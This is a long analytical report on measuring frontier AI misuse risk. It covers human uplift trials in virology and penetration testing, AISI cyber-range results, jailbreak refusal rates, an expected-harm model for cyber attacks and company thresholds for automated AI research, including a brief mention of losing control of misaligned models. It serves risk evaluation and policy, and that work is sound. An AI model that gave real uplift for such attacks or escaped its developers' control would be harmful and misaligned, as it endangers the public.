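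The largest public trial in a physical laboratory had a much less impressive result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus. The control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for misuse.

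Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that models more than doubled the success rate. A standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval for the difference, from about 10 percentage points lower with models to 7 points higher. Readers who see only the ratio may conclude that the trial established very little and miss that any benefit was probably small in absolute terms.

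Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved far harder. They found more signs of a benefit in partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with models got that far. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement (interval 0.74 to 2.62), but they chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished.

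A large uplift in this kind of trial would not imply an equally large increase in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### The Virology Capabilities Test as a substitute

Developers report how well a model answers biology questions on its own more often than they report uplift trials. The Virology Capabilities Test is cheap to run, and major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, so it is closer to a common metric than any uplift trial. Opus 4.5 scored 48% and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, both far above the human experts' average. Anthropic counts any score at or above that average as notable.

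The score estimates the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone. It is measured without participants or a control group, so it can't show what a person gains from using the model. This was one reason for the laboratory trial. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

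Zhang and colleagues gave people the same test. Novices using the internet scored 5.1%, and novices using models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Used this way, the test measures an uplift of about 23 percentage points, but only on written questions.

A model's own score can be well above or below what people achieve with its help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices using models did better, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone.

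Small score changes are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test in 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these shifts meaningful, but they are larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1.

Epoch AI argues that tests like this don't address the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger, and that answering those doubts probably requires laboratory trials. It still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards on the evidence available at the time. A high virology score is therefore a reasonable ground for precaution, even though it is not an estimate of uplift.

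### Cyber, software and AI research

Controlled trials of uplift in cyber attacks appear to be much rarer. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 people, mainly by experience in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One person in each pair could use the coding agent Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model, and the other could not use a language model. Security experts rated the severity of 128 findings on a five-level scale.

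The researchers also ran the agent alone on the same network with the same budget, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. Testing the agent alone would therefore have recorded a complete failure at that stage, without showing whether the agent was useful to a skilled person. Biology has the opposite problem, since models often score higher alone than novices do with the models' help.

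Uplift can also be positive for one outcome and negative for another. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned study of developers repairing security flaws. Its hypothesis is that a language model will speed up their work but make their repairs less secure.

Becker and colleagues (2025), at METR, randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers did in their own projects. Developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the tools of early 2025, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Hong and colleagues cite this study among trials whose results are often surprising given benchmark scores.

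That gap between belief and measurement matters for AI research, where developers have relied partly on staff surveys. In Anthropic's survey for Opus 4.5, 9 of 18 employees reported that the model had at least doubled their productivity. The survey had no control group and included only heavy users, so a reported "100% improvement" doesn't measure the same thing as a doubling in a trial.

### Which trials can be compared

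| Trial | Participants | Control group's tools | Task | Outcome | Model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams of several types | Internet | Plan a biological attack | Experts' rating of viability | On |
| Anthropic, attack planning, 2025 | Contractors in groups of 8–10 | Basic internet resources | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Rubric score | Removed |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | 28 PhD-level biologists in three groups | Internet | Write a laboratory protocol | Critical failures | Removed |
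| Anthropic, Mythos 5, 2026 | 10 PhD chemists | Internet | Plan involving a novel chemical agent | Experts' grades | Removed |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Web search | Attack plans in four domains | Ratings and estimated chances | Before extra safeguards |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet | Questions and computer tasks | Accuracy | On |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet, AI blocked | Laboratory work | Tasks completed | Classifiers off |
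| *Beyond Automation* | 40 people, matched by experience | Anything except language models | Authorised attack on a network | Severity of findings | Publicly available tool |
| Becker and colleagues | Experienced developers | Usual tools without AI | Software tasks in their own projects | Time taken | Ordinary products |

The most reliable comparisons are within one trial. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were tested with the same task, rubric, time limit and control group, so the drop from 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is fair evidence that the newer model helped more, although the groups were small. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 is weaker because the time limits differed.

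Amazon's four scenarios come closest to a shared metric across types of weapon, because one team applied the same decision rule to all of them. But the participants' backgrounds differed by scenario, and the fictional nuclear smuggler had a budget of $75,000 while the other attackers had $7,500. Only the radiological scenario met the rule, though this doesn't show that radiological weapons are the greatest risk.

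The best candidates for a comparison between organisations are Anthropic's attack-planning trial and the biology part of Amazon's trial. Participants in both had to write attack plans, and the control group had internet access. The published results use different scales, but one panel of experts could regrade both sets of plans with a single rubric. The comparison would still need adjusting for any differences in participants, time limits and safeguards.

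The two large novice trials, by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, used models from the same period and similar control conditions, so together they are good evidence that success on written tasks doesn't reliably carry over to physical ones. Their results, 4.16 and 0.79, can't be compared directly, because the first is an odds ratio for answering questions and the second is a ratio of completion rates in a laboratory. The effect sizes of the biology trials in the table also can't be compared with the cyber trial's, because there is no common scale for severe network flaws and completed laboratory tasks.

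### Uplift as a shared metric

Uplift is a good candidate for the common measure. A capability threshold is supposed to reflect what a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and a test of the model alone leaves out both the attacker and what the attacker could do without the model. Uplift is also easy to report in the same form for biology and cyber, as the extra share of people who succeed when they have the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that AI safety institutes coordinate routine, standardised uplift trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, considers uplift studies a closer match to real risks than many benchmarks, though it does not yet cover everything such studies should report.

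*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support, and because safety and productivity researchers use it for different questions. The term also fits the autonomy domain poorly, because when a model causes harm while acting on its own, there is no user whose performance could improve.

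The time and labor that uplift trials require are a serious obstacle. Hong and colleagues needed a staffed laboratory for eight weeks. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 usable participants, then had experts grade each plan four to six times. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed an uplift trial for only one of the seven developers it assessed, Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports no result from a trial with a control group, and says the company may skip such trials for models that do not advance the frontier. After reviewing that card, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with people.

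Developers can save money by replacing the control group with an estimate, but this makes the result less reliable. In an exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic had two-person teams design a defence against a crop disease in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. At eight hours a day, that implies the teams were about 36 times as fast, a far larger multiple than any in the controlled trials. But nobody did the work without AI, so the multiple is only as accurate as the graders' estimate.

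Small samples are a related problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people in each group, while a rise from 40% to 60% requires only about 95. Uplift is therefore hardest to study on tasks that few people can complete, and the most dangerous tasks are likely to be among them. Anthropic's chemistry trial for Mythos 5 had seven people with the model and three without. A trial this small can detect a very large effect but can't estimate its size precisely.

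The baseline also changes over time. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the control group how to avoid AI summaries in Google's results, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI tools. As AI becomes part of ordinary search, the control condition will resemble real internet use less and less. The models can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants gained access to GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last.

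One response is to stop trying to produce a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should describe how the model changes what people do. These descriptions could help a developer design safeguards, but outsiders couldn't use them to check whether two models fall on the same side of a threshold.

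Counting the steps that people complete is a possible compromise. It uses information from everyone who makes some progress, so it needs fewer participants than counting only complete successes. AISI already reports steps for its cyber ranges. Laboratory and cyber trials could both report how many more steps people complete with a model. However, the steps would still differ in difficulty, and a model that helps with 20 easy steps may not help with the one that stops most people.

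## Expected harm as a common unit for cyber and biological risk

An uplift trial estimates how much a model improves someone's chance of success. The danger also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Anterola and colleagues propose combining all three into one figure, expected harm per year, so that company thresholds for cyber and biological risk can be compared.

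### How the calculation works

The proposal builds on Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Risk thresholds describe how much risk is too much, but AI companies had defined only capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues use risk estimates to decide where to set a capability threshold, and leave the decision to release a model to a wider assessment.

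For each kind of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $180 million a year, so the model adds $80 million.

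The last step adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access has an exposure factor of 1. If limiting access to vetted customers cuts the factor to 0.05, the added harm falls to $4 million. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, can have a factor above 1.

A test result is evidence about an attacker's chance of success, but it has to be converted into an estimate of that chance. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use panels of experts for this because no direct formula links test scores to real attacks. Each expert first estimates a quantity alone, such as the chance that an attacker gets past a certain stage, and gives a best guess and a range. The panel then discusses the estimates, and everyone estimates again. The experts repeat this for five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark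 task, so a risk model with 20 unknown quantities would need 100 estimates from every expert.

### Three tests for an indicator

A key risk indicator is the test result that goes into this calculation. According to Anterola and colleagues, Murray and colleagues set three requirements for such an indicator. It must be unsaturated, so that better models can still score higher. Other people must have validated it by independently replicating the results. It must also be relevant to the risk, meaning that it resembles what an attacker would really do.

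Anterola and colleagues judged the main cyber tests against these requirements in July 2026.

| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated by others? | Relevant to the risk? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI's 32-step range) | Yes | Partly | High | Main indicator |
| BountyBench | Yes | Yes | Moderate, covers one phase of an attack | Secondary |
| CyberGym, all 1,507 tasks | Yes, best score about 20% | Partly | High | Candidate |
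| CyberGym, OpenAI's own version | No, 81.8% on a subset | No | Unknown | Excluded |
| Cybench | No, about 93% | Yes | Partial | Excluded |

The two CyberGym rows are another case where one name refers to two measurements. An indicator can also become outdated quickly, as Cybench did. In March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* described a workshop in which experts converted Cybench scores into probabilities for a cyber risk model, and suggested also using the results for future AI models. Little more than a year later, leading models had almost no room left to improve on Cybench.

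Secrecy can also make validation harder. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Classifying a test would prevent criminals from studying it and developers from training on it, but it would also prevent independent researchers from replicating it.

### Results on the 32-step range

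Anterola and colleagues base their cyber proposal on full completions of The Last Ones. In 10 attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 completed it 0 times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude Mythos Preview 6 times. The table lists these results alongside AISI's other published results, all with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Full completions | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
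| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The comparison between 6 and 2 completions combines results from different dates. When The Decoder reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, AISI's figure for Mythos Preview was still 3 of 10. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Mythos Preview 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 3 of 10. Even a gap of 6 to 2 would not settle which model is better, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time.

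The last two rows come from a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had already solved the range, and that solving it was no longer limited to a small set of models. An average of 28.5 steps is 89% of the maximum. Anterola and colleagues had called the range unsaturated three days before CAISI published this, based on a best average of 22 steps.

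AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, may not be a useful replacement for long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI, but the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, so the range went from unsolved to saturated with no results in between. It does distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cyber risk, from Astra, for which OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating.

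Neither range measures the chance that a real attack would succeed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, cautions that no human or AI team responded to the attack on Zero Energy, although its machines had automated protection, and that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result does not measure uplift. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include active defenders.

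### The $67.9 billion estimate

In a worked example, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in cyber harm a year. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, then make assumptions about how many extra attempts the model would cause and how often they would succeed.

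| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
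| Ransomware against large organisations | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large organisations | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four rarer and more sophisticated kinds | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

Only the two 60% figures come from a test of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues state that they chose the other success rates and the numbers of extra attempts themselves. They did not use the kind of expert panel that Murray and colleagues recommend. They also chose the baseline attempts, success rates and harms so that the ten kinds of attack would add up to $500 billion.

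The model's test result has little effect on the total. With 2 completions in 10, the estimate falls from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion, and with none it falls to $49.9 billion. For a model that solved the range every time, the estimate would be $79.9 billion, so expected harm would differ by a factor of only 1.6 between the lowest and highest results on the main indicator. The difference is small because almost three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms, none of which the range tests.

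Using the range result as a real success rate is also a large assumption, because the range has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues made a second estimate by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack. They got 8.4% instead of 60%, and they don't resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would reduce the two rows for large organisations from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

Other choices make the estimate too low. The table counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out existing criminals who use the model to succeed more often. For ransomware against large organisations, the assumed baseline is 50,000 attempts with a 50% success rate. If the model raised the rate to 60% for those attempts as well as for the 5,000 new ones, it would add $32 billion in expected harm instead of $12 billion. Doing the same for the first six rows would raise the overall total to about $164 billion.

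The figure for extra attempts could also be far too low if attacks become cheap. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 5,000 extra ransomware attempts in the table would cost $840,000 in computing, which a single successful criminal group could afford. Computing is only one of an attacker's costs, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attacks may come to depend more on what AI can do than on how many criminals there are.

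The absence of a visible disaster doesn't refute the estimate. Epoch AI describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its public launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. But the estimated harm from a model at GPT-5.5's level is $55.9 billion, and most of that harm would be ordinary fraud. It is also only 11% of an annual total that nobody knows to within a factor of three. That uncertainty makes the estimate hard to confirm as well.

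### How much difference the release makes

The exposure factors change the result far more than the test score does. For a model at Mythos Preview's level, Anterola and colleagues get these totals:

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access without extra safeguards | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
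| Access for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The exposure factor combines who can get access, how much of the model's ability remains, how much those people can use it, how often the provider fails to detect misuse, and how much leaks in other ways. For vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which are better at posing as legitimate users. These factors are also unsourced assumptions.

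With these factors, a weaker model can look more dangerous than a stronger one. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in only 1 of 10 attempts, but Moonshot AI planned to release its weights. With a 10% success rate in the two rows for large organisations and an exposure factor of 2, the same calculation gives about $106 billion, well above the figure for public access to Mythos Preview. Restricting one model also helps less once an open model matches its abilities. AISI found in July that open models were closer to the frontier on cyber tests than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months.

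Published measurements of safeguards don't translate easily into exposure factors. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If exposure equalled the share of requests that got through, Astra's factor would be 0.085. But repeated attempts would raise exposure, and account closures would lower it. The tests also use requests designed to defeat safeguards, and most criminals may not try as hard.

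### The legal line

Anterola and colleagues judge whether harm is too large by using the legal threshold in California's SB 53, which New York's RAISE Act shares. That threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. To bring expected harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

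The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm holds even with a much lower baseline. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is $13.6 billion. If the baseline is the $16.6 billion of losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, which is certainly an underestimate of global harm, the added harm is about $2.3 billion. But this sensitivity test varies only the baseline. The assumed increase in attempts, 10% to 20% for the most common attacks, is not supported by comparable evidence.

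A more basic problem is that the $67.9 billion is an annual total, while the $1 billion in SB 53 applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues point this out and use the legal figure only to indicate scale. The difference is large in their estimates, where only two of the ten kinds of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise on a national scale, average more than $1 billion of harm per success. Their assumptions imply about 0.0026 extra successes of these kinds a year, or one every 380 years. Attacks through a shared supplier average $500 million, so some of those would also exceed $1 billion, but the assumptions imply only about one extra success every three years.

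Under the same assumptions, the model is therefore at 68 times the threshold if all harm counts, but may be below it if only single catastrophes count. A government worried about fraud would reasonably use the annual total, but SB 53 is about catastrophes, so most of the $67.9 billion is irrelevant to it.

### April 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI applied different thresholds to two models in the same month. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted testing of the model's cyber capabilities before release. OpenAI also added safeguards and a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which OpenAI says vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they do security work.

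Mythos Preview did at least as well on the range, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. But it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because the policy has no cyber threshold. They argue that a shared threshold would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

Anthropic restricted the model to a group of trusted partners anyway. The software developer Simon Willison quoted its announcement that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", and explained that he and others outside the group would have to wait. By the expected-harm calculation, this release was safer than OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. If we treat Anthropic's arrangement as access for vetted customers and OpenAI's as public access with safety filters, the added harm is about $0.3 billion for Mythos Preview and $33 billion for GPT-5.5.

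Both companies acted, but OpenAI did so under a rule that outsiders could read in advance. Anthropic could have decided differently, or could reverse its decision for its next model, without breaking its own policy. A shared threshold would mainly have made the restriction predictable.

### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens and a fixed harness, is distinguishable from zero. This is the lowest of several planned thresholds, and higher ones would cover finding new flaws and breaking into well-defended networks. Without relying on the dollar estimate, they argue that the first completion marks a real change because no model before 2026 completed the range, and that a threshold at zero is harder to dispute than one at 5%.

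To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. A model with no chance of success never succeeds, so even one success puts the lower end above zero and meets the requirement.

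| Successes in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

The rule gives the same answer as checking whether at least one run succeeded, however many runs there are, so a single lucky run is still enough to determine the result.

Counting one success is defensible for a dangerous ability, since a model that has broken into a network once can presumably do it again. But when a model rarely succeeds, the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would set off the trigger 23% of the time with 5 runs, 40% with 10 and 92% with 50, so a developer that runs fewer tests is more likely to stay below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of runs in advance, but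 that number would also have to be the same for every developer.

This weakens the evidence that earlier models could not complete the range. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but no successes in 10 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 31%. They list Opus 4.5 as having no successes in 15 runs, but AISI limited those runs to 10 million tokens. It gave the model only 5 runs with the full 100 million, and no successes in 5 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 52%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also describes five runs on this range.

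Two other rules would make real use of the interval. The first would trigger safeguards only if the interval's lower end exceeded a stated rate, such as 5%. With 10 runs, that takes three successes, so GPT-5.5 would have triggered safeguards under its later result but not under its first. The second would require the developer to show that the upper end is below 5%, which takes at least 72 runs without a success. If each run cost about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, the test would cost roughly $12,000.

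Saturation matters less for a trigger than for tracking progress. Leading models now complete the range often, so the range can't rank them, but it can still show when a new developer's model or an open model reaches the level that Mythos Preview reached in April. Kimi K3's single success would have set off the trigger.

### Why one stage may not matter much

A biological attack would need several stages to succeed in turn. Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages have worked. In this invented example, the stages have letters instead of names, and a model improves only stage A.

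| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Stage D | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| With the model | 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 2.25 in 10,000 |

The model more than doubles the chance of success at stage A, but the attack still almost always fails. Current tests mostly measure stages where the obstacle is a lack of information. Anterola and colleagues think barriers remain at stages that depend on equipment or practical skill, although laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may be lowering them.

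This reassurance depends on looking at the difference rather than the ratio. The chance of success rises by only 0.0125 percentage points, but it is 2.25 times as high, and so is the expected harm. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 a year to 2,250. When the harm is large enough, a small change in a small probability can still raise expected deaths by far more than the 50-person line.

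Alternative routes weaken the reassurance further. If an attacker can get past stage B in three independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the formula for repeated tries gives about a 14% chance of passing it. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then almost three times as high as the table shows, with or without the AI model. Anterola and colleagues think two of the stages in their biological model have such alternatives. An AI model could also help by pointing out a route the attacker had not considered, and a test that covers only one route would miss that. But the formula assumes that attackers can try every route, so alternatives help less when an attacker has the time or money for only one.

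### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues set no biological threshold, because no available indicator meets all three requirements.

| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated by others? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Part of one stage |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | The earliest stage |
| ProtocolQA, with open-ended answers | Nearly saturated | Yes | Troubleshooting in early stages |
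| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partly, used only by OpenAI | Practical skill in middle stages |
| Anthropic's uplift trials with experts | Not applicable | Partly, not replicated | Most stages, on paper |

The uplift trials come closest to measuring the whole process, but each developer designs its own, and outsiders can't repeat them. The virology test provides little evidence about the stages where most attempts would probably fail.

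By the same strict standard, the main cyber indicator doesn't fully qualify either. In July, Anterola and colleagues noted that nobody had independently replicated the results on The Last Ones. CAISI later carried out an assessment, but jointly with AISI, which built the range. Leading models now average 28.5 of 32 steps, so the range also barely meets the requirement to be unsaturated. Cyber's clear advantage is relevance, since testers can let a model carry out a whole attack in simulation.

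Even with a better test, estimates of biological risk would be harder to check than estimates of cyber risk. Cyber researchers can compare their estimates with records of breaches, insurance claims and known software flaws. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so researchers can't observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. Expert panels can make more careful guesses and state their uncertainty more honestly, but they have no record of attacks to check those guesses against.

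Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate a range for the model's effect on each stage. A Monte Carlo simulation would then draw a random value from each range, multiply the values together, and repeat this thousands of times. The model would meet the threshold if the chance of success at least roughly doubled at the 90th percentile of the results and the improvement came from the hardest stages. Without the second condition, the improvement at stage A in the example would be enough to meet the threshold.

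The biological threshold treats uncertainty in the opposite way from the cyber trigger. Read literally, its 90th-percentile rule would require safeguards at a 10% chance of a doubling, so wider uncertainty makes the threshold easier to reach. The cyber trigger's lower confidence bound is meant to delay the requirement until the evidence is strong. Thresholds set in these two ways would not be equally strict, even if both used expected harm.

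### Dollars and deaths

The cyber estimate is in dollars, and the biological model would count casualties. Anterola and colleagues compare each with its own threshold in the legal definition, $1 billion for cyber and 50 people for biology, rather than converting one into the other. They argue that this makes expected harm a common measure for both.

Expected harm gives cyber and biological risk a common method, but a common unit also needs an exchange rate between dollars and deaths. If SB 53's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people are equally bad, each person counts for $20 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which refers to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, implies closer to $100 million each. At the first rate, $67.9 billion of cyber harm is equivalent to about 3,400 deaths, and at the second, about 680. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's definition was written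 as an exchange rate, and SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. US government agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they assess regulations. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible way to convert between deaths and dollars, but they consider the choice of value contestable.

An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Millions of small frauds that together cost $50 billion a year have the same expected harm as a disaster that costs $5 trillion once a century. Insurance and law enforcement can deal with the frauds, but a society may not recover fully from the disaster. Anyone who thinks large catastrophes deserve extra weight would need to report both the average and the chance that a single event exceeds a given level of harm.

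### What defenders gain

The cyber estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit, although a model that can find and exploit flaws can also help people repair them. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption by letting defensive AI cancel some or all of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware. Cancelling half would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Cancelling all would still leave about $18 billion from attacks on larger targets, so they conclude that the expected harm from public access would remain far above $1 billion.

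This test assumes that defenders can stop only the new attacks. Better defences would also stop some existing attacks, which cost an assumed $500 billion a year. If defensive AI reduced that figure by 14%, it would cancel the $67.9 billion, and a larger reduction would mean that releasing the model lowered total harm. The conclusion about public access therefore depends on the size of the real reduction. There is no good estimate of it, but 14% is not obviously unrealistic.

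Leaving out defence also biases comparisons between ways of releasing a model. Every restriction lowers the estimated harm, so internal use always looks safest, even if thousands of hospitals and small firms would have used the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for trusted defenders try to keep some of that benefit while excluding attackers. To compare them with a public release, a tester would need to know how many attacks each arrangement prevents as well as how many it makes possible.

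## Speed of AI progress as a threshold for automated AI research

An estimate of expected harm starts from a list of attacks that a model might help with. There is no such list for automated AI research, in which models do the work of building better models, because a model can be dangerous here without anyone misusing it. The worry is that much more capable models will arrive before people have prepared for them. Anterola and colleagues write that these new models could enable attacks that existing defences can't handle, that they could be harder to understand, or that people could lose control of them. They don't model these outcomes, because automated AI research has no historical precedent.

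The three companies instead base their thresholds on the speed of progress, which matters whichever harm comes first. Anthropic reasons that faster AI research could make every other threat in its policy develop very quickly. Google DeepMind cites the risks of misuse and of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) adds that developers would probably use a model that reached the threshold in their own AI development, so it could be risky even without a public release.

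### Three speeds and three baselines

The Anthropic column below comes from version 3.4 of its policy. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns use the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce. OpenAI has not changed its framework since then, and Google DeepMind mentioned no change to this threshold when it announced version 3.1.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
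| How much faster | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | "Substantially" |
| Compared with what | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| For how long | Two years' progress in one year | Several months | Not stated |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | The company used the model to speed up development |
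| Whether a forecast counts | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic would also consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anterola and colleagues used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which set a threshold that was easier to meet. That version compared progress only with the rate expected without AI. The current version also compares it with the fastest extended rate, measured over at least three generations of models. It also requires that further acceleration seem likely, whereas version 3.2 required only that it be possible.

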